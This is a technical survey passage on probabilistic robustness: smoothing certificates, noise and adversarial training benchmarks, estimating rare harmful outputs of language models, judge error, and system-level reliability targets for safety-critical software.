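The proof works because the attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ but not the noise that $g$ adds afterwards. The attack only moves the centre of the noise from $x$ to $x+\delta$. Nobody knows how $f$ behaves around the new centre, but the worst case is a classifier that gives the top label on one side of a plane at right angles to $\delta$ and another label on the far side. For that classifier, the probability of the top label falls from $p_A$ to

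$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Because this worst case could be the real classifier, the radius is also the largest possible one for anybody who knows only the label probabilities, as Cohen and colleagues show.

If the base classifier correctly classifies a particular image of a 3 with probability 0.99 under noise with $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33 = 0.58$. An attacker could change a single pixel by up to 0.58, or all 784 pixels by about 0.02 each, and $g$ would still classify the image as a 3. With $p_A = 0.9$ the radius is 0.32, and with $p_A = 0.5$ it is zero.

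The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier $g$. An attacker may still find an image within 0.58 of the original that fools $f$, so anyone who certifies $g$ and then installs $f$ to save time is not protected by it. Even for $g$, the certified label can be wrong.

*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) points out that $p_A$ has to be estimated from a sample, because nobody can run $f$ on every possible noisy image. The certificate therefore has an error probability $\alpha$. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the label "3", the zero-failure rule with $\alpha = 0.001$ gives $p_A \ge 0.9993$ and a radius of 0.80. If only 100 copies are run and all agree, it gives $p_A \ge 0.933$ and a radius of 0.38. At 3 milliseconds per run, the larger sample takes 30 seconds per image. The paper warns against saving time by cutting the sample equally for every image,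 because the resulting loss of radius is hard to predict.

Baluta and colleagues use smoothing as their main example of why density matters to a defender. In their drawing, the smoothed version of B classifies the input correctly and the smoothed version of A doesn't, so B is the better base classifier even though its nearest adversarial example is closer. This is right if the defender measures density under the noise that $g$ adds. Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ on 784 pixels has a typical length of 7, twelve times the certified radius of 0.58, so a density measured inside the small ball that the attacker can reach gives little information about $p_A$.

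### Training with random noise

The radius grows as the base classifier's answers under Gaussian noise become more consistent, as *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) notes. Developers can improve this consistency through training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss on the training images. Noise augmentation, which Wang, Webb and Rainforth proposed for probabilistic robustness, adds a fresh random perturbation to each image every time the network trains on it. The method then minimises

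$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\,L(x', y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y$ the true label. One random draw per image is enough, so this takes hardly more computation than ordinary training.

The average loss can be low even when a few perturbations have very high losses. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise the conditional value at risk, the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the perturbations. This requires several noise draws per image. PRBench uses 20, so with $\rho = 0.05$ the worst share would be a single draw. *PRASS* follows a similar procedure but uses the entropic value at risk.

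Bungert and colleagues build their penalty for misreading the original image into this objective and minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max\big\{L(x,y),\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\rho\big(L(x',y)\big)\big\}\Big].$$

The larger of the loss on the original image and the loss in the tail determines the penalty. Doubling the loss doubles both terms, so the formula needs no extra constant to balance them.

Robey and colleagues report that their method takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. But when Zhang and colleagues timed both for PRBench, the method took 61 seconds per pass through the CIFAR-10 training set and PGD training took 30. Which is faster depends on the settings, because 20 noise draws require 20 runs of the network per image, while a 10-step PGD attack requires 10 gradients.

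### Training against attacks

Adversarial training replaces the average over perturbations with a maximum:

$$\min_{\text{weights}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

No one can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack, usually PGD, and train on the images the attack produces. Several variants add a penalty when the network's output on the altered image differs from its output on the original.

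Zhao argues that the perturbation with the highest loss isn't the best one to train on if the goal is a lower failure probability. He compares the loss around an image to a landscape and would train on the widest peak instead of the tallest. The method, AT-PR, looks for the adversarial example that has the most adversarial examples around it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} k \quad \text{such that every input within distance } k \text{ of } x+\delta \text{ is adversarial.}$$

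This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so in PRBench, AT-PR approximates it by running five PGD attacks from different starting points. It estimates how far each result lies from the decision boundary and trains on the one farthest from it.

In high dimension, even a wide peak fills very little of the permitted range. For a CIFAR-10 image, a maximum-norm ball half as wide as the range fills $2^{-3072}$ of it, or about $10^{-925}$. Removing one such ball would not noticeably change the failure probability. If AT-PR works, it must be because training on such examples moves the decision boundary over a much larger region.

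*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, starts from a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The published bound contains entropies and a divergence between two distributions, but it reduces to a simple argument. The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. When the network errs, that probability is at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln 2$. By Markov's inequality, the failure probability under random noise is then at most

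$$\frac{\text{average loss under the noise}}{\ln 2}.$$

An average loss of 0.01 limits the failure probability to 1.4%.

Improving this bound means lowering the average loss under random noise, which is also the aim of noise augmentation. The new method estimates this average differently. It uses noisy gradient steps to draw small perturbations that are likely to fool the network, then gives less weight to those with high losses, as in importance sampling. With enough samples per image, the estimate converges to the average under plain Gaussian noise.

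The practical version draws only one perturbation per image and weights it by $e^{-\beta L}$, with a very small $\beta$ such as 0.001. An image with a loss of 10 has only 1% less weight than an image with zero loss. With so small a $\beta$, the program is close to ordinary adversarial training with a different attack, and the theory of the bound no longer explains what it does.

The reported results are still good for strong random noise. At a noise scale of 0.2, a ResNet-18 trained this way had a robustness of 80.62% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.03% after PGD training. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 59.78% and 46.90%. Accuracy without noise was within a percentage point of the PGD-trained model's on both datasets. But accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% with PGD training to 32.53% with this method on CIFAR-10, and from 22.48% to 17.50% on CIFAR-100, so the method is a poor choice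 against an attacker.

Removing the weights changed the CIFAR-100 result by 0.05 points for ResNet-18 and by about three points for a wider network, so the benefit of the weights is uncertain. The comparison includes eight other training methods but not noise augmentation, which is the natural competitor according to the theory.

### PRBench

Before PRBench, researchers comparing training methods for probabilistic robustness used different measures and tested few adversarially trained networks. PRBench covers 229 trained networks, ten architectures and seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to photographs in 50 classes. Its 13 training methods include ordinary training, several kinds of noise augmentation, tail-risk training, AT-PR and six forms of adversarial training.

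Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.03, and tested them at that radius and at 0.08, 0.1 and 0.12. For each test image that a network classified correctly without noise, they drew 100 noisy versions and recorded the share that the network still classified correctly. They also ran four attacks at radius 0.03. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise.

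| Training | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy under C&W attack | Robustness at 0.03 | Robustness at 0.12 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| Conditional value at risk | 89.91% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 47.39% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |
| PGD | 83.83% | 49.18% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |
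| KL-PGD | 87.55% | 47.06% | 99.63% | 94.72% | 27 |

Zhang and colleagues introduced the KL-PGD variant to separate the effect of the attack from that of the loss. Its attack changes the network's output as much as possible, and it then trains on the result as PGD training does.

Noise training gives no useful protection against attacks. Tail-risk training does better under the 20-step PGD attack, with an accuracy of 33.45%, but accuracy falls to zero under the C&W attack. The PGD result alone would therefore greatly overstate the network's robustness to attacks.

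All the attack-based training methods score above 99% at radius 0.03 and above 93% at 0.12, even though they were designed for the worst case. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also provides probabilistic robustness, but that training for probabilistic robustness does not provide adversarial robustness. They suggest that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at random noise.

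### The price in ordinary accuracy

The robustness scores exclude every image that a network misclassifies without noise, which hides the main disadvantage of adversarial training, its lower accuracy on the original images. The network with PGD training misclassifies 16.17% of the original images, and none of these errors count against its robustness score of 99.63%. Each network is therefore scored on a slightly different set of images, probably the easier ones.

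Multiplying the score by the accuracy without noise also counts the errors the network makes without noise, which the score leaves out. For ordinary training at radius 0.03, this gives $0.9485 \times 0.9764 = 92.6\%$, the share of all noisy test images that the network classifies correctly both before and after the noise is added. For PGD training it gives 83.5%. The next table gives this product for three radii and also includes training with Gaussian noise augmentation.

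| Training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% |

The products slightly underestimate accuracy under noise, because noise sometimes corrects an error by chance. This makes little difference at radius 0.03. Robey and colleagues measured accuracy directly under the same noise on their own networks, and their results are within 1.5 points of these products.

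Which network is better therefore depends on the noise the user expects. Ordinary training beats PGD training by nine points at a radius of 0.03 (eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale) but loses by 35 points at 0.12 (31 steps). Gaussian-noise training matches PGD training at 0.12 and clearly beats it at the two smaller radii, without the extra computation that an attack requires.

This advantage disappears when the test noise at radius 0.12 is Gaussian instead of uniform. The same calculation then gives 65.8% for Gaussian-noise training and 76.7% for PGD training. But the noise during training never exceeded 8/255. An engineer who expected noise four times as strong would presumably train with it, and PRBench doesn't show how well that works.

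The effect of training also depends on the network. For the largest transformer in PRBench, which was pre-trained on other images, ordinary training gives 86.7% at radius 0.12, PGD training 85.6% and uniform-noise training 89.1%. Adversarial training offers this network no advantage against uniform noise at any radius in the benchmark, and it took 950 seconds per pass instead of 82.

Adversarial training also makes a network more robust to random noise, but it lowers accuracy, so this robustness is a bonus only for users who already accept that loss to protect against attackers. On this evidence, noise augmentation is the better choice for a post office with a slightly noisy scanner. A bank that reads cheques needs adversarial training or smoothing, and will misread more unaltered cheques as a result.

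Adversarial training also leads to a larger gap in robustness between training images and new ones. For ResNet-18 at radius 0.03, Zhang and colleagues report that robustness is 11.4 points higher on the training images after PGD training, and 4.83 points higher after uniform-noise training. These gaps must count misclassified images, since a score of 99.63% on new images could not be 11.4 points higher on the training images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to the maximum in the adversarial objective, which makes the loss change less smoothly as the weights change. Failure rates measured on the training images would be underestimates under either method, but by more than twice as much after PGD training.

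## Failure probabilities for generative models

The digit classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so chance enters only through the input. A language model builds its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a safe answer on one run and a harmful one on the next. Image generators also produce a different picture each time, because they start from random noise.

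A pixel value can change by a tiny amount, but the smallest possible change to a text is one character, which can turn "a red ball" into "a red bell". Generated outputs also have no label to be compared with, so a person or another model has to judge whether each one is a failure.

### Two sources of chance

Let $D$ be the distribution of prompts, $M(\cdot \mid x)$ the distribution of outputs for the prompt $x$, and $h(x,y) = 1$ if the output $y$ is a failure. The failure probability is then an average over both:

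$$p = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\big[q(X)\big], \qquad q(x) = P_{Y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\big(h(x,Y) = 1\big).$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call $q(x)$ the elicitation probability of the prompt $x$. An average elicitation probability of 0.1% can mean that every prompt fails once in a thousand runs, or that one prompt in a thousand always fails. A user who repeats a randomly chosen prompt 1,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing a failure in the first case and a 0.1% chance in the second.

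Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a test can miss when it uses only one response per request. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without attempting to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they generated one response with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and sampled 10,000 more at random.

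| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

In the last column, a request counts the same whether one of its responses was harmful or 5,000 were, so the column is not a failure probability. It does show that $q(x)$ is small but not zero for many requests that the models appear to refuse.

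### Errors of the judge

In this experiment, "harmful" means that another language model, trained as a judge, gave the response a score of at least 0.75 out of 1. If a judge catches a share $s$ of the failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the good outputs, it flags a share

$$P(\text{flag}) = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

of all outputs. With $p = 0.1\%$, $f = 1\%$ and a judge that catches every failure, this is 1.1%. About 91% of the flags are false, and anyone who took the flag rate for the failure probability would overstate it elevenfold. If the judge misses a fifth of the failures, 93% of the flags are false.

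In principle, a tester can solve the equation for $p$:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{flag}) - f}{s - f}.$$

This only works if the tester knows $f$ very precisely. If $f$ is 0.9% instead of 1%, the same flag rate implies $p = 0.2\%$ instead of 0.1%. To measure $f$ with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points, a tenth of the original $p$, people would have to label about a million good outputs.

Having people check the flags takes far less work. In 10,000 outputs, the judge would raise about 110 flags, 10 of them for real failures. Checking them removes the false flags but doesn't find the failures the judge missed, so the tester also needs an upper bound on the miss rate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) computes one with the Clopper–Pearson method, from how many labelled attacks the judge caught and missed.

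An upper limit on the judge's miss rate and one on the probability of a failure it catches together limit the model's overall failure probability. Suppose the judge misses 15 of 300 labelled failures. Its miss rate is then at most 8.1% with 97.5% confidence. If the judge catches 10 confirmed failures in 10,000 outputs, the probability of a failure that it catches is at most 0.184%, also with 97.5% confidence. The overall failure probability is therefore at most $0.184\% / (1 - 0.081) = 0.20\%$ with 95% confidence. The labelled failures must be a random sample of the failures the model actually produces, which is hard to obtain when the model rarely fails.

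Counting prompts with at least one flag is even more sensitive to false flags. If a judge wrongly flagged one good response in 10,000, a model that never failed would appear to fail on 63% of the requests in the table. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B implies a false-flag rate of at most about one in 50,000 on that model's responses, if the rate is the same for every request. Most of the higher figures are therefore probably real, unless the judge makes more mistakes on the other models' responses.

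### Typing errors in prompts for images

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *ProTIP*, carried probabilistic robustness over to text-to-image models. Their question is how often a random typing error makes the pictures worse. For one prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Change 10% of the words by inserting, deleting, substituting or swapping letters, or by imitating a slip on the keyboard. Discard the result if its meaning has moved too far from the original, as measured by CLIP, a network that represents texts and images as comparable lists of numbers.
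2. Generate a set of images from each version of the prompt, and use CLIP to score how well every image fits the original text.
3. Test whether the scores for the changed prompt are significantly lower. If they are, count the change as a failure.
4. Repeat with new changes until an adaptive Hoeffding bound shows that the robustness exceeds the target, or until the budget runs out.

Generating images takes a lot of computation, so the third step tests the scores in up to five stages and stops early when the answer is clear. For one caption and Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 changes were harmless. The test identified 246 of these after the first stage and 97% before the last. It also identified 68% of the harmful changes before the last stage. In another experiment with 36 captions, running the changed prompts through a spelling corrector made the model more robust. Of the three correctors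 compared, the Python package Autocorrect did best overall.

The formal definition counts a change to the prompt as harmless only if the distribution of generated images stays exactly the same. Almost any change shifts that distribution slightly, so nearly every prompt would have a robustness close to zero under this definition. Measured robustness is higher because a test with a limited number of images misses small differences, and it would fall if each test used more images. A robustness requirement should therefore state the smallest drop in score that matters.

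The reported sample sizes also don't fit the published bound. Zhang and colleagues report that 70 to 100 changes were enough to verify a robustness of 0.8 for one prompt. With natural logarithms and 95% confidence, the bound gives a margin of 0.24 after 100 changes, so even if none were harmful, the result would support a robustness of only 0.76. Verifying 0.8 takes at least 146 changes. An exact binomial test needs only 14 changes if none is harmful, or 76 if at most nine are.

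### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton studied rarity alone by removing the randomness of the output and the need for a judge. Their models always pick the most likely token, and a failure is the output of one particular token chosen in advance. The prompts come from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or random English words, in which each token is drawn independently.

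Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ in models with one, two or four layers. They allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens. To get reference values, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random prompts. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in that many runs, so the rarest reference values have an error of around 50%.

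One group of methods uses importance sampling and looks for prompts that produce the token. The other extrapolates from activations. It records the activations just before the final layer for $n$ random prompts and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

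Importance sampling was more accurate in this comparison, but Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it doesn't require finding a failure. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

The ranking depended on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Many importance-sampling estimates were exactly zero, for which the scoring formula is undefined, so they first adjusted all the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A tester who needs an estimate doesn't have the true probabilities and so can't make this adjustment. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison without it in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Importance sampling often returned zero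 for the rarest tokens. Extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu also applied multi-level splitting to the activations instead of the prompts. The resulting estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from token to token, and some were far too low. Whether splitting or extrapolation scores better depends on how heavily underestimates are penalized. Extrapolation scores better under Wu and Hilton's formula, which gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 to one ten times too high. Under a roughly symmetric penalty, splitting scores better for two of the three models and ties for the third. For a safety limit, overestimating is better than underestimating, but neither method guarantees an overestimate. Splitting also samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and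 running it longer doesn't correct the error caused by a poor fit in the tail.

Angell and colleagues estimate $q(x)$ for whole responses. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, sample from this altered model, and reweight the results. With 10 to 20 times fewer samples, their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary responses, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. At that level, however, the estimate from ordinary responses is based on only about one harmful response per request. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a random walk through complete responses, where each step keeps the beginning of the current response and generates a new ending.

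### Forecasts from the most dangerous prompts

An evaluation might contain 1,000 prompts, while a deployed model receives billions. Jones and colleagues use the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities to forecast how high that probability will go among many more prompts. They convert each probability into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln q)$. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, implies that for many distributions

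$$\ln P\big(\psi(X) > t\big) \approx a\,t + b$$

when $t$ is large. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and along the fitted line it falls by another third each time prompts become ten times rarer. One prompt in 10,000 should then have an elicitation probability above 0.2%, one in 100,000 above 1.7%, and one in a million above 6.5%. About 90% of the average failure probability comes from the 0.1% of prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, and an evaluation with 1,000 prompts would typically include one of these.

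To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most of these tests, they used the probability of one specific harmful response, which can be computed in a single pass through the network. The forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

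The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to real use, because it counted sampled responses that contained a telltale word. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half.

These forecasts have no error bars and depend on only ten prompts. The longest extended to about a thousand times as many queries as the evaluation, well short of a billion. The forecasts are useful as a warning that a model with no failures in evaluation may still fail over many more queries, but they can't be used to certify that a failure probability is below a limit.

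### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

The exact binomial bound does provide a certificate if each run uses a new random prompt and a new random output. *Lumos* (2025) specifies the distribution of prompts as a program. One program draws multiple-choice questions from a medical knowledge graph, and another puts randomly assembled jailbreak text before a request for private information from the Enron emails. *Lumos* applies Clopper–Pearson intervals at 95% confidence to 200 or 1,000 samples. If no failures occur, the upper bounds are 1.5% and 0.3%, respectively.

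*C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies an upper bound on the risk of unsafe text from a model with a guardrail (a filter that checks the text). It can also select guardrail settings that keep the risk below a chosen level. Because it tests several settings on the same data, it divides the permitted error among them.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) handles the two sources of chance separately. For a single prompt, it computes bounds on the failure probability instead of sampling responses. The algorithm builds a tree of possible responses, multiplies the token probabilities along each branch, and always extends the most likely unfinished branch. If the finished responses that fail have a total probability of 0.1 and the acceptable ones have 0.6, the failure probability lies between 0.1 and 0.4, because the remaining 0.3 belongs to unfinished responses, which may or may not fail.

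This works better for proving that a prompt is dangerous than for proving that it is safe. In a response of 100 tokens where the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9, the single most likely response has a probability of only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. Proving a failure probability below 0.1% would require checking more than 37,000 responses, and in practice far more, because the other responses are less likely.

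BEAVER combines these bounds with a random sample of prompts to get a confidence interval for the share of risky prompts, meaning those whose failure probability exceeds a threshold. This is the same kind of measure as Robey and colleagues' share of fragile images. In tests on open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, Wadhwa and colleagues report with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts are risky. The figure applies to adversarial instructions wrapped around a request, so it is little evidence about ordinary users. Wadhwa and colleagues propose that developers publish such rates in a model's documentation for each prompt distribution and each judge, so that buyers could recompute them for their own prompts.

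### When users change their prompts

Each of these figures applies to one distribution, whether random hexadecimal text, machine-written queries about poisons or adversarial instructions. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment share the same distribution. They suggest using past queries or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications as models improve. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no intent to deceive the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

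If it is known that no prompt is more than $C$ times as common in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most $C$ times the tested one. When $C = 10$, a certificate that the tested failure probability is at most 0.01% guarantees at most 0.1% in use. But a single prompt that spreads online can go from practically never occurring to thousands of uses a day, and then there is no useful limit on $C$. If that prompt reaches 1% of all traffic and fails 5% of the time, it adds 0.05 percentage points to the failure probability, five times the certified value.

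Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible prompt some probability, but $C$ then becomes enormous. If each token of a 20-token prompt has a probability of one in 1,000, the whole prompt has a probability of $10^{-60}$ in the test. The model could then fail on that prompt every time even if its failure probability on the test distribution were only $10^{-50}$.

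A random sample of recent traffic is the most defensible choice of prompts for measuring the failure rate in ordinary use, but the resulting bound on the failure probability holds only while the traffic stays similar. No fixed distribution can represent attackers, because they choose each prompt after seeing how the model answered the last one.

### Long conversations and tasks

A model that writes code or operates a computer may take hundreds of steps to complete one task. If each step fails with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a task with $k$ steps contains at least one failure with probability

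$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k .$$

If each step fails independently with probability $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, the probability of at least one failure is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000. Keeping it at 1% over 1,000 steps requires a failure probability of about one in 100,000 per step.

Steps in the same task are rarely independent. If each step has an overall failure probability of 0.1%, the probability of at least one failure in 100 steps can be as low as 0.1%, when all the failures fall in the same few tasks, and cannot exceed 10%. Independent steps would give 9.5%, which is close to the worst case. These figures apply only if the 0.1% was measured on steps from real tasks. A rate measured on opening prompts may be far too low for the fiftieth step, where the input includes earlier mistakes.

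*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a lower bound on the probability that a turn is safe, whatever the state of the conversation. Raising this bound to the power of the number of turns gives a valid guarantee without assuming independence, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the conversation gets longer. To slow the decline, the method groups similar states into modes and bounds turns within a mode separately from transitions between modes. If turns within a mode are safe with probability 0.999 and transitions with probability 0.99, the simple bound for 100 turns is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The mode-based bound is 86% if there are at most five transitions, but 37% if the conversation can change modes at every turn.

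A per-turn bound also misses failures that emerge only over several turns. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes sessions in which every message passes the filter but the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe, for example because harmless pieces of information add up. To capture these failures, the property function has to score the entire session. A tester can then treat each independent session as one trial and apply the zero-failure rule, but has to measure the judge's miss rate on whole sessions too.

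## From a network's failure probability to a claim about the system

For a pedestrian detector to cause an injury, a car must act on its output, a pedestrian must be in the car's path, and everything else that should stop the car must fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, treat safety as a property of a whole system in its environment, because that is where the hazards are. They note that the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. In their position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object that assurance has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that the opposite shift is needed.

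To turn a network's failure probability into a rate of accidents, an engineer needs to know how many inputs arrive per hour, which errors are hazardous, and how often the other safeguards fail at the same time as the network.

### A camera at ten frames a second

Take a car's camera whose network processes 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. With $p = 10^{-4}$, the network gets 3.6 frames wrong per hour on average. Suppose the car's software ignores brief errors, so that an error becomes hazardous only when it lasts for five frames in a row, or half a second. If errors in different frames were independent, such runs would occur at a rate of

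$$36{,}000 \times (10^{-4})^5 \approx 4 \times 10^{-16} \text{ per hour},$$

or about once in 300 billion years.

But consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so whatever confused the network in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose an error persists to the next frame with probability 0.9. One wrong frame in ten then starts a new run, which makes 0.36 runs an hour, and a run reaches five frames with probability $0.9^4$. The rate becomes

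$$36{,}000 \times 10^{-4} \times (1-0.9) \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.24 \text{ per hour},$$

or about once every four hours. Both calculations use the same $p$, so a test on independently drawn frames cannot tell the two cases apart.

| Probability that an error persists to the next frame | Runs of five or more wrong frames per hour | Average length of an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (independent frames) | $4 \times 10^{-16}$ | 1.0 frames |
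| 1% | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1.0 frames |
| 10% | 0.0003 | 1.1 frames |
| 50% | 0.11 | 2 frames |
| 90% | 0.24 | 10 frames |
| 99% | 0.035 | 100 frames |

The last row has fewer hazardous runs than the row above it, but its average error lasts ten seconds. A driver-assistance specialist interviewed in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) works towards a target of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour. To meet this target through the five-frame rule alone, the camera's errors would have to persist from one frame to the next less than 0.8% of the time, which is hardly plausible when frames are a tenth of a second apart. A tester therefore has to measure persistence on consecutive frames.

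Five wrong frames in a row may also be the wrong pattern to look for. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her several seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time it did so, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. A requirement that limited only consecutive missed detections would not have covered this failure.

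Dong and colleagues use two established techniques to work out which errors matter. In a hazard and operability study, engineers consider what would happen if the output of each function in the design were missing, late or wrong. They then draw a fault tree, which shows the combinations of failures that lead to each hazard, and use it to divide the permitted accident rate among the components.

For the camera, such a tree might require a run of five wrong frames, a pedestrian in the car's path during the run, and a radar that misses the pedestrian too. If one run in 1,000 coincides with a pedestrian in the path, and the radar misses 1% of those pedestrians, the hazard occurs at a rate of

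$$0.24 \times 0.001 \times 0.01 = 2.4 \times 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}.$$

That is 240 times the $10^{-8}$ target. The 1% must be the radar's miss rate when the camera has already failed. If heavy rain causes many of the camera's failures and also raises the radar's miss rate to 30% on those occasions, the result is $7 \times 10^{-5}$, even if the radar's average miss rate is still about 1%.

The safety target is a social decision. Dong and colleagues suggest requiring the system to be at least as safe as a human or a system without machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that the public is 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by autonomous vehicles than of accidents caused by human drivers.

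### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculate how much testing such targets require. They count every wrong output as a system failure and treat errors as independent, so the earlier formula for tasks with many steps applies, with each input as one step. Their example is an aircraft control system that must have a failure probability of at most $10^{-9}$ on a ten-hour flight. At 10 inputs a second, the permitted failure probability per input is $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$. If a system just met the requirement, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

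Under the zero-failure rule, demonstrating the car's target of $10^{-8}$ per hour at 95% confidence requires 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years.

Systems that act rarely are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and needs a tenth of a second to test each input, could reach the same reliability target in 16 days of testing. A camera network receives inputs constantly, but it can process recorded frames faster than real time. If every wrong frame were a failure, supporting a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour would take about $10^{13}$ frames. Processing them would take about a year on 1,000 graphics processors at 3 milliseconds per frame, which is possible but expensive. Obtaining the frames is harder, because they have to be independent, representative and correctly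 labelled. Butler and Finelli also warn that checking whether an answer is right often takes much longer than producing it.

They also examine reliability growth models, which predict the failure rate of a repaired program from its earlier failures. For one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last of these bugs would take 340,000 years. The method is even harder to apply to a network, which has no separate bugs to remove.

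Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993. They started from an assessor with no opinion about the failure rate before testing. If the system then runs for $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that it will survive another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is therefore only one half. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that engineers could combine testing with other evidence, such as good development practice. They concluded that this would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough for the most demanding requirements.

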